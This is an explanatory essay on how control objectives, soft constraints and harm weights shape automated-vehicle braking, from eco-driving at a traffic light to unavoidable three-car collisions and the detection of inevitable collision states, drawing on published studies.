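# Why good and bad are hard to write into the control objective of an automated vehicle when a fatal multi-vehicle collision cannot be avoided

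## Control objectives, and the easy case of a car approaching a traffic light

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for part or all of a journey. The controller is the part of the software that issues these commands. Its designers have to give it a way to rank possible commands, and they do this with a control objective, which is a quantity that the controller minimizes or maximizes within set limits.

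For most driving, engineers can write a good objective and show that it works. This is harder when several occupied vehicles are about to collide and someone may die whatever the car does. Designers must then also decide what counts as harm, how to compare one harm with another, whose harm to include, and whether some acts stay forbidden even when they would save lives. A car approaching a red light raises almost none of these questions, so it is a useful example of how an objective works.

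### How a controller chooses

A controller starts from the state, the set of numbers that describes the present situation. For a car near a traffic light, these might be its position and speed, the distance to the car ahead and the seconds until the light changes. The control input is whatever the controller can alter, such as the acceleration. A model of the vehicle can be used to predict how the input will change the state. For example, a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds will slow to 13 m/s and travel 28 m in that time.

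Prediction yields many possible drives, and a cost function gives each of them a number, which the controller minimises. A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so the controller maximises it. Either is usually a sum of terms, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts against the others. The controller must satisfy a hard constraint whatever the score, but it may break a soft constraint for a stated penalty. *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (Hasanzadeh, Kargarian and Farasat, 2026) makes avoiding a collision a hard constraint and keeping the normal following distance a soft one. Putting collision avoidance first is a judgement about what matters, though nobody is likely to dispute it.

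Model predictive control is one of two common methods in this field for turning an objective into driving. It plans a short stretch ahead by optimisation, carries out the first step, then measures the state again and makes a new plan. Because each plan overlaps the last, the controller can adjust when something unexpected happens. In *Robustness and Resilience Evaluation of Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real car. The car started 160 m from a traffic light, and the researchers prolonged the red phase as the car arrived. Controllers that optimised their plans performed more consistently as the disturbance grew than controllers that followed an analytical formula, although the formula did about as well without a disturbance.

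In reinforcement learning, most of the work happens during training. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden et al., 2019) describes how the program observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. Over many repetitions, it learns a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Designers can give a sparse reward, only at events such as reaching the destination or crashing, or a dense reward, at every step. Sparse rewards are easy to define but slow to learn from. With either kind, designers specify the reward rather than the driving itself, so a policy can collect the reward in a way they did not intend.

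### One car, one light, three sets of weights

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and is 150 m from a red light that will turn green in 12 s, and that the signal broadcasts this timing by radio. At that speed the car reaches the line after 10 s, two seconds too early. If it averages 12.5 m/s instead, it reaches the line just as the light changes and passes without stopping.

A simple cost for this approach is

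J = pE + qD + rA

where E is the energy in kilojoules that the car spends on regaining speed, D is the delay in seconds compared with a car that met no light, and A is the squared acceleration added up over the drive, which stands in for discomfort. The letters p, q and r are the weights. There are two constraints: do not cross on red, and keep a safe gap of two seconds behind any vehicle ahead.

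The best drive depends heavily on the constraints as well as the weights. Without the red-light rule, the best drive under this cost is to hold 15 m/s and run the light after 10 s. The car then never has to regain speed, loses no time and does not brake, so J is zero for any choice of positive weights. The gap rule can also override the weights. If a car ahead crosses the line at 12 s, the car behind may not cross until 14 s, and its average speed falls to 10.7 m/s.

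The weights determine how the drives that obey both rules rank. The table compares four such drives for a 1,500 kg car with no vehicle ahead, measured to a point 300 m beyond the light. The arithmetic is illustrative and leaves out air resistance, rolling resistance and any energy recovered by braking. The base weights are p = 0.01, q = 1 and r = 0.2.

| Drive | E (kJ) | D (s) | A (m²/s³) | J, base weights | J, r five times larger | J, p ten times larger |
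|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 15 m/s, brake late at 3 m/s², speed up again | 167 | 6.1 | 60.8 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 34.9 |
| Brake at once to 12.3 m/s, hold, speed up again after the line | 55 | 2.2 | 8.1 | **4.3** | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Slow gently for all 12 s to 10 m/s, speed up just as gently | 94 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | **9.1** | 14.2 |
| Brake at once to 12.3 m/s and stay at that speed | 0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.5 | **7.2** |

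The car brakes at 1.5 m/s² in the second and fourth drives, and speeds up again at the same rate in the first and second.

With the base weights, the car brakes briefly and then returns to its old speed. A larger weight on acceleration produces the long, gentle slowing, which uses more energy and more time. A larger weight on energy keeps the car slow after the light, because the energy needed to regain speed now outweighs the time saved. The ratio of two weights determines how much of one quantity the car will accept to reduce the other by one unit. Under the base weights, it will use up to 100 kJ to save a second, compared with only 10 kJ in the last column.

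Late braking is worse than the second drive on all three terms, so it would lose under any positive weights. Some improvements therefore need no judgement about priorities, and weights matter only once the plainly wasteful drives have been ruled out. *Field Evaluation of Eco-Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, an earlier road test of cruise control that used signal timing, for example, found average savings in both fuel (31%) and travel time (9%).

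A research controller looks much the same with more detail filled in. Ozkan, Kibalama and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-Aware Eco-Driving Control in CAVs via Learning-based Terminal Cost Model*, applied model predictive control to a simulated plug-in hybrid. The state consists of speed, battery charge and travel time, and the inputs are the acceleration and whether the engine runs. The car may pass a light only within its green window and must stay two seconds behind the predicted path of the vehicle ahead. At each step the cost is

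c = (γ × fuel rate ÷ reference fuel rate + 1 − γ) × time

so the single number γ, between 0 and 1, does the work of p and q above. At γ = 0 only time counts, and at γ = 1 only fuel. (Comfort has no term of its own, though limits on the acceleration bound it.) The controller plans 200 m ahead in steps of 10 m, and a neural network estimates the cost of the trip beyond that point.

When Ozkan and colleagues gave that network information about a traffic jam further on, fuel use fell by 6.5% on a 2 km route and by 2.6% on a 5 km route, while travel time rose by 1.7% and 0.1%. A benchmark that minimised the same cost with perfect knowledge of the whole route used only 25.6 g of fuel on the short route, compared with 67.6 g for the network. Closing that gap would require better forecasts and better approximation, but no change to the definition of a good drive.

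### What makes this objective easy to write

Instruments can measure every term in the cost, and sometimes the terms share a natural unit. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) prices a truck's energy and its driver's time in euros. A designer can therefore use the driver's wage and the price of energy to work out how many kilojoules a second of the driver's time is worth. Without other traffic, the best policies that completed the trip cost about 3.74 euros over 3 km, close to the calculated optimum of 3.68.

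It helps that one haulier would normally pay both bills. Similarly, in the traffic-light example, the people in the car lose the time and feel the braking, and they or the car's owner pay for the energy. If they dislike the balance, they can ask for a different one, and nobody else has much reason to object.

The separation is never perfect, because a slow vehicle holds up the traffic behind it. *PriEco-DRL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using a speed controller for electric buses, trained by reinforcement learning and tested on a simulated Amsterdam corridor with three signalised junctions. With the weight on travel time doubled, the buses had an average delay of 190 s and used 247 kWh in total. With the weight on energy doubled instead, they had an average delay of 238 s and used 185 kWh. Private cars on the same roads had an average delay of 292 s in one case and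 308 s in the other, so the choice of weights mostly affected the bus company and its passengers.

Sun and colleagues also tested a bad reward in one trial, keeping the terms for energy, comfort and safety but removing all those for efficient progress. The policy earned this reward by driving very slowly. Energy use dropped to 121 kWh, but compared with equal weights on the full reward, the average bus delay rose from 220 s to 480 s, unscheduled stops rose from 48 to 112, and the delay to private cars grew by almost half. *Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025) reports a milder case of the same omission. Its planner had no limit on travel time, and it used up to 39% less energy than a human driver but its trips took longer.

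In both cases an ordinary test exposed the problem, and restoring or adding a term fixed it. Such tests are easy to repeat. *InterSim* (2026) presents a driving simulator and compares 70 trips by human drivers with 70 by a rule-based program that used signal timing. The program used 27.5% less energy per kilometre over the 300 m before the light. If it had used more, nobody outside the simulation would have been affected. Even on a real road, a poor weight of this kind wastes time and energy, and it can be corrected for the next trip.

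Finally, the car can satisfy all its constraints at once, even when the rules are stricter than "do not cross on red". The planner by Hasanzadeh and colleagues lets the car enter a junction only if the light is green, the car can clear the junction before the green ends, and the lane beyond has room. However many such rules designers add, the car can nearly always satisfy them by slowing down early enough and waiting.

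That fallback hides a weakness in many objectives. In the reward that Sun and colleagues used, a collision subtracts 10 points, and each one-second step in which a bus stands still away from a bus stop without good reason subtracts 5. Read as value judgments, these numbers make a collision exactly as bad as two seconds of needless standing. Nobody intended that comparison. The collision penalty only has to steer training away from collisions, and a separate layer of rules corrects accelerations that would leave too little headway. The exact figure probably matters little while the bus can avoid hitting anything, but it starts to matter when every option includes a collision.

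### When every manoeuvre may kill someone

In a fatal multi-vehicle situation, several vehicles are involved and every available manoeuvre carries a substantial risk of killing someone. A car may be in one when the car in front brakes hard and another is following close behind. Better engineering can make such situations rarer, but *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) argues that even perfectly functioning automated vehicles will crash, that they will have to make complex ethical decisions in some crashes, and that there is no obvious way to encode human ethics in a computer.

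An unavoidable fatal collision removes every condition that made the traffic light easy. No instrument can measure, before the impact, how badly each person will be hurt, and no bill shows how to weigh one person's death against another's lasting disability. A later trip cannot make up for a death. The constraint "collide with nobody" can no longer be satisfied, so the controller needs an order in which to give up its constraints. The people affected are in different vehicles, and most of them had no part in choosing the software. Designers cannot repeat the collision with real people to find out whether a weight is wrong. They can repeat it in simulation, but the simulation calculates harm only in the way they have chosen to model it.

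Much of the literature approaches this problem through two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes how writers have adapted the story by replacing the tram with an automated vehicle, the bystander with the vehicle's pre-programmed software, and the track with a road with barriers. The adaptation also changes the decision, because the bystander chooses once, on the spot, whereas programmers choose long beforehand and for every vehicle that runs their code.

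In Jason Millar's tunnel problem, published in 2014, a car on a single-lane mountain road is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the lane. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill its passenger. Millar asked what the car should do and who should decide, since an engineer who decides in advance is making an end-of-life decision for someone else. In both stories, the deaths are certain and only one vehicle has a choice, and researchers disagree about how much we can learn about real crashes from such cases.

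## Three cars braking when some collision cannot be avoided

Three cars in a single lane are enough to make a collision unavoidable. In *Ethical V2X*, Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023) use this setting to study how a car should brake when its choice affects the cars ahead of and behind it. Car 1 leads, followed by car 2 and then car 3. When an obstacle appears, car 1 brakes as hard as it can. A radio warning reaches the other two cars, which start braking a moment later. Car 3 also brakes as hard as it can, so only car 2 has a choice, which is to apply any constant deceleration up to its maximum.

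The model assumes that the cars stay exactly in line, without swerving or spinning. Each pair of neighbours can collide only once, and the cars keep braking after a collision. Car 2 knows the speeds, gaps, masses and braking capacities of its neighbours, which those cars broadcast. These assumptions make the problem much easier than a real emergency, but they make it possible to calculate the outcome of each choice.

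### Why full braking can be the wrong choice

In the paper's first example, cars 1, 2 and 3 travel at 20, 18 and 20 m/s. Cars 1 and 3 brake at 6 m/s², and car 2 can brake at up to 7 m/s². Car 2 starts braking 0.5 s after car 1, and car 3 starts 0.8 s after it. The gap is 12 m between cars 1 and 2 and 10 m between cars 2 and 3.

A car's stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

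so car 1 stops after 33.3 m and car 3 after 49.3 m. Car 2 travels 9 m before it starts braking and another 162/a metres afterwards, where a is the deceleration it chooses.

To avoid hitting car 1, car 2 has to stop within 45.3 m, which is the 12 m gap plus the 33.3 m that car 1 covers. This requires a deceleration of at least 4.46 m/s². Car 3 needs 49.3 m to stop and has a gap of 10 m, so car 2 has to travel at least 39.3 m to avoid being hit from behind. Car 2 can therefore decelerate at no more than 5.34 m/s².

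Any deceleration between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s² avoids every collision. Full braking does not, because at 7 m/s² car 2 stops about 7 m too early for car 3. (Two cars can also collide while both are still moving, and Sidorenko and colleagues have separate formulas for this, but in this example the stopping distances determine the answer.)

The objective is still easy to write at this point. Designers can make "no collision" a hard constraint and use comfort or any other minor consideration to pick a value from the range.

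### When no deceleration works

Suppose both gaps are 7 m and everything else stays the same. The paper does not include this case, but the same arithmetic applies. Car 2 must decelerate at 5.17 m/s² or more to stop behind car 1, but at 4.86 m/s² or less to leave enough room for car 3, so no deceleration satisfies both conditions.

Varying the deceleration would not help. Car 3 needs 16 m more than car 1 to stop, so the two gaps must total at least 16 m whatever car 2 does, but they total only 14 m.

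If "no collision" is a hard constraint, the optimisation problem is now infeasible: no solution satisfies all its constraints. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, a 2025 paper on industrial controllers, explains that the controller then cannot produce a control input, so an auxiliary controller has to take over. Similarly, *Dodging the Moose* (2026) tested a real electric vehicle that had to avoid a suddenly appearing obstacle, and added a simpler planner, modelled on human drivers, for moments when the optimisation was infeasible or settled on a poor solution.

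Designers usually prevent this with soft constraints, using a slack variable to measure how far the plan breaks a limit and penalizing that amount in the objective. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is an early source for the method. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) describes a driving controller that, like the planner by Hasanzadeh and colleagues, softens only the following distance. With gaps of 7 m, though, relaxing the following distance does not help, and the collision constraint itself must be relaxed. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds slack to the collision constraint for this reason.

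Let s₁ be the distance in metres by which car 2's planned stopping point overshoots the space behind car 1, and let s₂ be the distance by which car 3's overshoots the space behind car 2. If car 2 brakes at any deceleration between 4.86 and 5.17 m/s², s₁ and s₂ add up to 2 m, so car 2 can reduce one only by increasing the other by the same amount.

With a linear penalty, the total is p₁s₁ + p₂s₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the weights. If the weights are equal, every deceleration in that range has the same total penalty. If p₁ is even slightly higher, the plan with the lowest penalty puts the whole 2 m shortfall between cars 2 and 3. With a squared penalty, p₁s₁² + p₂s₂², equal weights split the shortfall into 1 m each, at a deceleration of 5.01 m/s². Making p₁ a hundred times larger than p₂ still leaves an overshoot of 2 cm towards car 1.

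So the form of the penalty affects who gets hit, though engineers may choose it for other reasons. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) used squared penalties in a controller with four ranked tiers of rules: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. They acknowledge that a high enough linear penalty would make the controller satisfy a tier's rules exactly whenever possible, whereas a squared one barely penalizes small violations. They chose the squared form because it made their solver more reliable over 28,131 runs.

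Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints in this controller. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint with the highest penalty, and a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can in principle outweigh a small safety violation. All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, which only has to cover the largest violation. So if the vehicle has to come too close to one car, coming equally close to a second car at the same time adds nothing to the penalty. This would be a poor way to compare collisions with different numbers of victims, though it may be a reasonable shortcut for ordinary driving, where the controller performed about as well on safety and traffic rules as the recorded human drivers across 150 simulated scenarios.

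A very high penalty does not solve the problem. *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains that a softened problem with high enough penalties has the same solution as the hard-constrained one when a collision-free plan exists. When there is none, the optimiser returns the plan with the smallest constraint violation, which may not be the plan that does the least harm. Impact speed grows roughly with the square root of the overshoot, so two overshoots of 1 m could mean two impacts, each at about 70% of the speed of a single impact with 2 m of overshoot. A squared penalty is lower for the two impacts, but overshoot in metres does not measure whether people would be better off.

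An alternative is to relax constraints in a fixed order. In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) simulated a slow car approaching a crossing when a pedestrian suddenly turns out to be 1 m closer than predicted. The car can exceed its comfort limit on how abruptly it brakes, and it can also exceed its limit on how hard it brakes. An ordinary softened controller mainly relaxed the limit on abruptness when the penalty weights were 10 on abruptness and 1,500 on hard braking, but mainly relaxed the limit on hard braking when they were 100,000 and 10. Quan and colleagues argue that tuning such weights cannot guarantee a strict order of priority, and that it gets harder as the number of slack variables grows. Their method tries a ranked list of relaxations, and the car stops in time.

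However, every item on that list concerns comfort, and the algorithm never relaxes the collision constraint. If the change is too large to handle by relaxing the listed items, the algorithm reports failure and exits. With 7 m gaps, designers have to decide what should happen after it exits.

### Putting a price on each car's collision

Sidorenko and colleagues replace the missing constraint with a measure of harm. If cars 1 and 2 collide, the harm to car 1 is

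H₁ = m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂) × Δv

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two cars and Δv is the difference between their speeds just before the impact. The harm to car 2 is the same expression with m₁ on top. If a car of 1,000 kg and a van of 3,000 kg collide with a speed difference of 4 m/s, the car suffers a harm of 3 and the van a harm of 1. The formula reflects the fact that the lighter vehicle undergoes the larger change of speed, which accident research links to injury. It does not estimate how likely anyone is to die, which requires a separate injury curve.

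The controller then adds up the harm to all three cars:

H = W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ + W₃H₃

Sidorenko and colleagues use the weights W to describe the "importance" of each vehicle. Setting all of them to 1 gives the total harm, and setting two of them to 0 makes the controller protect a single car. The researchers say that the ethical principles behind these values are "out of our scope". In an interview published as Halmstad University's *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars* (2024), Sidorenko says that the three vehicles may carry different numbers of passengers and can cooperate to "save the most people". This suggests one possible set of weights, but the formula also works with any other set.

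Their second numerical example has gaps of 5 m and 7 m, so some collision is certain. To find the best deceleration, the algorithm tries each value, works out which pair collides first, updates the speeds after the impact and checks for a second collision. The results fall into four ranges:

- Below 4.14 m/s², car 2 runs into car 1, and car 3 stops in time.
- From 4.14 to 5.01 m/s², car 2 runs into car 1, and then car 3 runs into car 2.
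- From 5.01 to 6.62 m/s², car 3 runs into car 2 first and pushes it into car 1.
- Above 6.62 m/s², car 3 runs into car 2, and car 1 escapes.

According to the paper's text, sparing car 1 takes a deceleration below 6.62 m/s², but the paper's collision times show that it takes a higher one. Car 2 suffers some harm in every range. To spare car 3, car 2 must brake gently enough to hit the car in front, although it could brake much harder.

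The table below shows how much depends on the weights in this case. It uses the same gaps and speeds, but assumes that all three cars have equal masses. It also assumes that each car keeps its deceleration after an impact, and that colliding cars separate at 0.3 times their closing speed, the figure in the paper. The last three columns give the weighted sum H, first with equal weights and then with one car's weight doubled.

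| Car 2 brakes at | Collisions, with speed difference | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Equal weights | W₁ doubled | W₃ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 m/s² | 2 into 1 at 4.7 m/s | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | **4.7** | 7.0 | **4.7** |
| 5.00 m/s² | 2 into 1 at 3.4 m/s, then 3 into 2 at 3.6 m/s | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| 5.02 m/s² | 3 into 2 at 1.5 m/s, then 2 into 1 at 4.3 m/s | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
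| 6.70 m/s² | 3 into 2 at 4.8 m/s | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | **4.8** | 7.2 |

With equal weights, hitting car 1 and being hit by car 3 are almost equally bad. If each car is instead weighted by the number of people in it, and car 1 carries two people while the others carry one each, car 2 should brake hard to avoid hitting car 1. If the second person is in car 3 instead, car 2 should brake gently and run into car 1, even though the physics is the same.

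In the two middle rows, an increase of 0.02 m/s² reverses the order of the collisions and lowers the total harm from 7.0 to 5.8. No road car controls its braking that precisely in an emergency, so if an optimiser selects a value near such a jump, the actual crash may differ from the predicted one. Sidorenko and colleagues noticed the jump in their harm function and left the choice of a robust deceleration to future work.

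Measuring harm by the square of the speed difference, rather than the speed difference itself, can change the ranking. With the square, the single collision at 4.00 m/s² scores 22.0 and the two collisions at 5.02 m/s² score 20.7, so the plan with two collisions now looks better. Both measures appear in this line of research, and neither is obviously wrong. All the impacts in the table are fairly slow, at 17 km/h or less, so the example shows how the choice works rather than a crash in which someone would probably die.

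Designers can also set a limit on harm instead of minimising it. In *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024) extended the model to include radio messages that may arrive late or not at all, and compared two plans. In the first, cars 2 and 3 brake fully as soon as the warning reaches them. In the second, they start braking at times agreed in advance, and car 2 brakes at a chosen rate, usually a weaker one. In one simulated example, the second plan reduced the expected harm from 2.66 to 0.18 and raised the chance of avoiding any accident from 15% to 94%.

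In another example, the agreed plan never avoided a collision, while immediate full braking did in 1.8% of cases. An objective that maximises the chance of avoiding a collision would therefore choose full braking. The authors consider this unreasonable and suggest accepting a harm of up to 2. The agreed plan stays within that limit 88.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for full braking. This suggestion seems sensible, but it depends on deciding that a harm of 2 is tolerable, and they do not defend that number.

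### Training a controller to brake

Constant deceleration is a serious restriction, since car 2 could otherwise brake gently at first and harder later. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that can change its deceleration at every step.

Their reward has four terms. The first penalises a collision in proportion to the square of the speed difference. The second is a penalty at every step where a collision with either neighbour is near in time or distance. The third penalises abrupt changes in braking, and the fourth is a fixed bonus if the episode ends without a collision. Three weights balance the penalties against each other and against the bonus. Two further coefficients, which play much the same role as the W's above, set the penalties for a collision with car 1 and for one with car 3. Wang and colleagues left the values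 to a planned code release.

Because a learned policy can behave unpredictably, they combined it with the earlier analytic method. When an emergency begins, the hybrid calculates the lowest harm that any constant deceleration could achieve. It then simulates the learned policy, adds up the harm, and uses whichever plan has the lower predicted harm.

They tested this in 10,000 random simulated scenarios, with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. The hybrids used two standard learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much the policy can change in each update, and soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the policy for varying its actions during training.

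| Strategy for car 2 | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration (analytic method) | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

These harm values use squared speeds, so they cannot be compared with those from the 2023 paper. Within the table, the improvement is large. Full braking does badly because car 2 starts braking earlier than car 3 and can brake harder, so a large speed difference builds up between them. More space between the cars can make this worse, because the speed difference has longer to grow.

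The hybrids may already be close to the lowest possible collision rate. Stopping distances alone imply that cars 1 and 3 have too little room between them in about 56% of scenarios with these ranges of speeds and gaps, whatever car 2 does. A better algorithm could therefore prevent few of the remaining collisions, though it could still make them less severe or change who is in them.

Another test shows why the number of collisions is a poor substitute for harm. Wang and colleagues used an incompletely trained PPO policy to see whether the hybrid would catch its mistakes. Over 5,000 trials, this policy had fewer collisions than the analytic method (75% against 85%) but a higher average harm (12.2 against 9.9). The hybrid did better than both, with a collision rate of 60% and an average harm of 7.4. This is good evidence that the fallback protects against poor training. It cannot protect against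 a poor definition of harm, because the hybrid compares both plans using the same formula.

In one scenario, car 1 was travelling at 22 m/s, 5 m ahead of car 2, and car 3 was 9 m behind. Wang and colleagues gave PPO and SAC the same reward and settings. The PPO policy first accelerated towards the braking car in front and then braked fully, which kept more distance from car 3. The SAC policy slowed down for most of the manoeuvre and kept more distance from car 1. Which neighbour received more protection therefore depended on the training algorithm, although the designers had not asked for either preference.

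The paper does not report whether either policy hit anyone in this scenario. If the delays and braking capacities were the same as in the other tests, any constant deceleration from 4.46 to 5.17 m/s² would have avoided every collision, and the scenario was not a true dilemma. This is also only one scenario, and other training runs might have produced other preferences. But when a collision is certain and two plans receive nearly the same reward, as the first and last rows of the harm table do under equal weights, small details of training could determine who gets hit. Designers would have to test for this directly, because the two hybrids' average scores are almost identical.

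All these results come from simulation, and they assume that car 2 has accurate figures for its neighbours' braking limits. In the first example, the gaps of 12 m and 10 m left car 2 a safe range of decelerations from 4.46 to 5.34 m/s². If worn tyres or a wet road limit car 3 to 5 m/s² instead of 6, it needs 56 m to stop, and car 2 can brake at no more than 4.38 m/s² without being hit from behind. That is below the 4.46 m/s² minimum, so no safe range remains. A controller that still relies on the broadcast figure of 6 would calculate that all three cars can stop safely, choose a deceleration from the old range, and cause a collision it had not predicted.

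## Whether a car can know that a death is unavoidable, and how often this happens

A controller that relies on a wrong braking figure can miss a coming collision, or calculate that a collision is certain when an available manoeuvre would avoid it. Such false alarms matter if designers write a separate objective for fatal situations, because the car has to detect a fatal situation before it can apply that objective.

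### Inevitable collision states

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is a state from which every path the vehicle could follow ends in a collision. Fraichard and Asama introduced the concept in 2004, in *Inevitable collision states*, to help plan safe routes. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wide wall 10 m away is already in such a state.

Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, give the formal definition. A state is an inevitable collision state if

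for every ũ there are a time t and an object Bᵢ such that A(ũ(t)) ∩ Bᵢ(t) ≠ ∅

where ũ is a complete sequence of control inputs, A is the space that the vehicle occupies, and Bᵢ(t) is the space that object i occupies at time t. In other words, whatever the vehicle does, at some moment it will overlap with something. The definition covers harmless bumps as well as deadly crashes, so a detector for fatal situations would also have to predict injuries, which adds further uncertainty.

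The region in which a car can no longer avoid a collision grows with the square of its speed, according to *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on motion planning. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 8 m to stop from 10 m/s, 33 m from 20 m/s and 75 m from 30 m/s.

Additional vehicles also enlarge the region of states from which a collision is inevitable. Savino, Giovannini and colleagues (2016), in *Inevitable Collision States for Motorcycle-to-Car Collision Scenarios*, note that the region for several obstacles is at least as large as the regions for each obstacle combined. It is larger in the example of three braking cars with gaps of 7 m, where car 2 could have avoided either neighbour alone but not both, so a detector that checked one neighbour at a time would miss the inevitable collision.

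A computer cannot apply the definition of an inevitable collision state directly, because it would have to check infinitely many control sequences over an unlimited time. Althoff and colleagues therefore test a finite set of braking manoeuvres that each bring the robot to a standstill. If one of them is safe, the state is not an inevitable collision state. If none is, there may still be a safe manoeuvre that the program did not try.

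*Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) calculates whole sets of reachable states instead of testing samples, but its example algorithm handles only static surroundings. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either too cautious or do not properly guarantee safety.

Too much caution is usually tolerable in route planning, since the robot keeps further away from danger. It is worse in a controller that selects whom to hit once it classifies a collision as inevitable, because the controller may stop looking for an escape that exists. The infeasible optimisation problems described earlier raise the same difficulty. If a planner finds no collision-free path, there may be none, or the planner may have missed one.

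### How prediction errors blur the boundary

The formal definition of an inevitable collision state assumes that the future positions of all other objects are known. Althoff and colleagues note that when other people's behaviour is unknown, nobody can decide whether a state meets this definition, so they calculate a probability instead. Bautin, Martinez and Fraichard, in *Probabilistic Inevitable Collision States*, define this probability as the lowest collision probability that any control sequence can achieve.

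*Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of this approach for motorway traffic. The model predicts a probability distribution for each vehicle's acceleration, with several peaks if the driver might do several things. The program calculates where these accelerations could take the vehicles and adds up the probabilities of all the states in which two of them overlap. In simulation, it identified crashes in which one vehicle cut in front of another.

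The approximations can matter when several vehicles are involved. Althoff and colleagues calculate the robot's chance of avoiding a collision in each short interval by considering only the most dangerous object. If two vehicles each have an independent 10% chance of hitting the robot in an interval, the true collision probability is 19%, but this method gives 10%. They state that their figure is a lower bound. That may be good enough for a slow robot among pedestrians, but it is less reassuring on a motorway.

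A small error in predicting how hard another car will brake can change whether a collision appears inevitable. In the example with 7 m gaps, car 3 brakes at 6 m/s² and a collision is inevitable. If car 3 could brake at slightly more than 6.4 m/s², car 2 would have a narrow range of decelerations that avoided both neighbours. Suppose car 2's estimate of car 3's braking has a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², both invented figures. The probability that a collision is inevitable is about 79%. In the remaining 21% of cases, a controller that braked hard to protect car 1 would cause a collision it could have avoided.

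If a car waits longer, it can judge with more certainty whether a crash is unavoidable, but it has less time to act. Savino and colleagues wanted an automatic motorcycle brake that would intervene only when neither the rider nor the car driver could prevent a crash. They tested their detection method in simulations of ten real crashes, all at junctions and all with riders who had not braked. The method detected that a crash was unavoidable at most 0.33 s before impact, and in two cases almost at the moment of impact. The automatic brake, with a target deceleration of 3 m/s², reduced the impact speed by at most 0.85 m/s. Even a car braking at 7 m/s² would slow by only 2.3 m/s in 0.33 s.

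In return for this delay, the method raised few false alarms. Savino and colleagues turned each crash into two near misses, one by moving the vehicles slightly and one by making the rider swerve. The method wrongly reported an inevitable collision in two of the twenty near misses. Both errors came after the rider had begun to swerve. The method assumes that the motorcycle is travelling straight, so a simple check for sideways movement could remove these errors. But twenty near misses are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for everyday traffic.

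### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose a situation where a death is unavoidable occurs once in 10 million km, and the detector catches every one but also gives a false alarm once in 1 million km. (Both rates are invented.) Over 10 million km, ten of the eleven alarms would be false, even though someone who drives 15,000 km a year would get a false alarm only about once in 67 years.

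Situations in which every manoeuvre is deadly are probably rarer than in this example. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, estimates that an automated car would have to travel 482 million km without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. This implies that human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 105 million km, and most of those crashes probably do not involve such a situation. If such situations arose once in 1 billion km and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, 1,000 out of 1,001 alarms would be false.

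How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does after an alarm. Suppose that the special objective lowers the probability of a death by 20 percentage points when the alarm is true. With ten false alarms for every true one, it would cause more deaths than it prevented if it killed someone in more than 2% of the false alarms. Braking a little earlier might kill someone far less often than that, but swerving into another vehicle would almost certainly do so more often.

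Ordinary driving produces many situations that look like the start of a crash. Goodall describes a driver who approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until the driver changes lanes, this looks identical to an imminent rear-end collision from the car at the end of the queue. Goodall argues that a car that guaranteed safety by evading every such threat would have to take evasive action many times a day, which would be impractical and dangerous.

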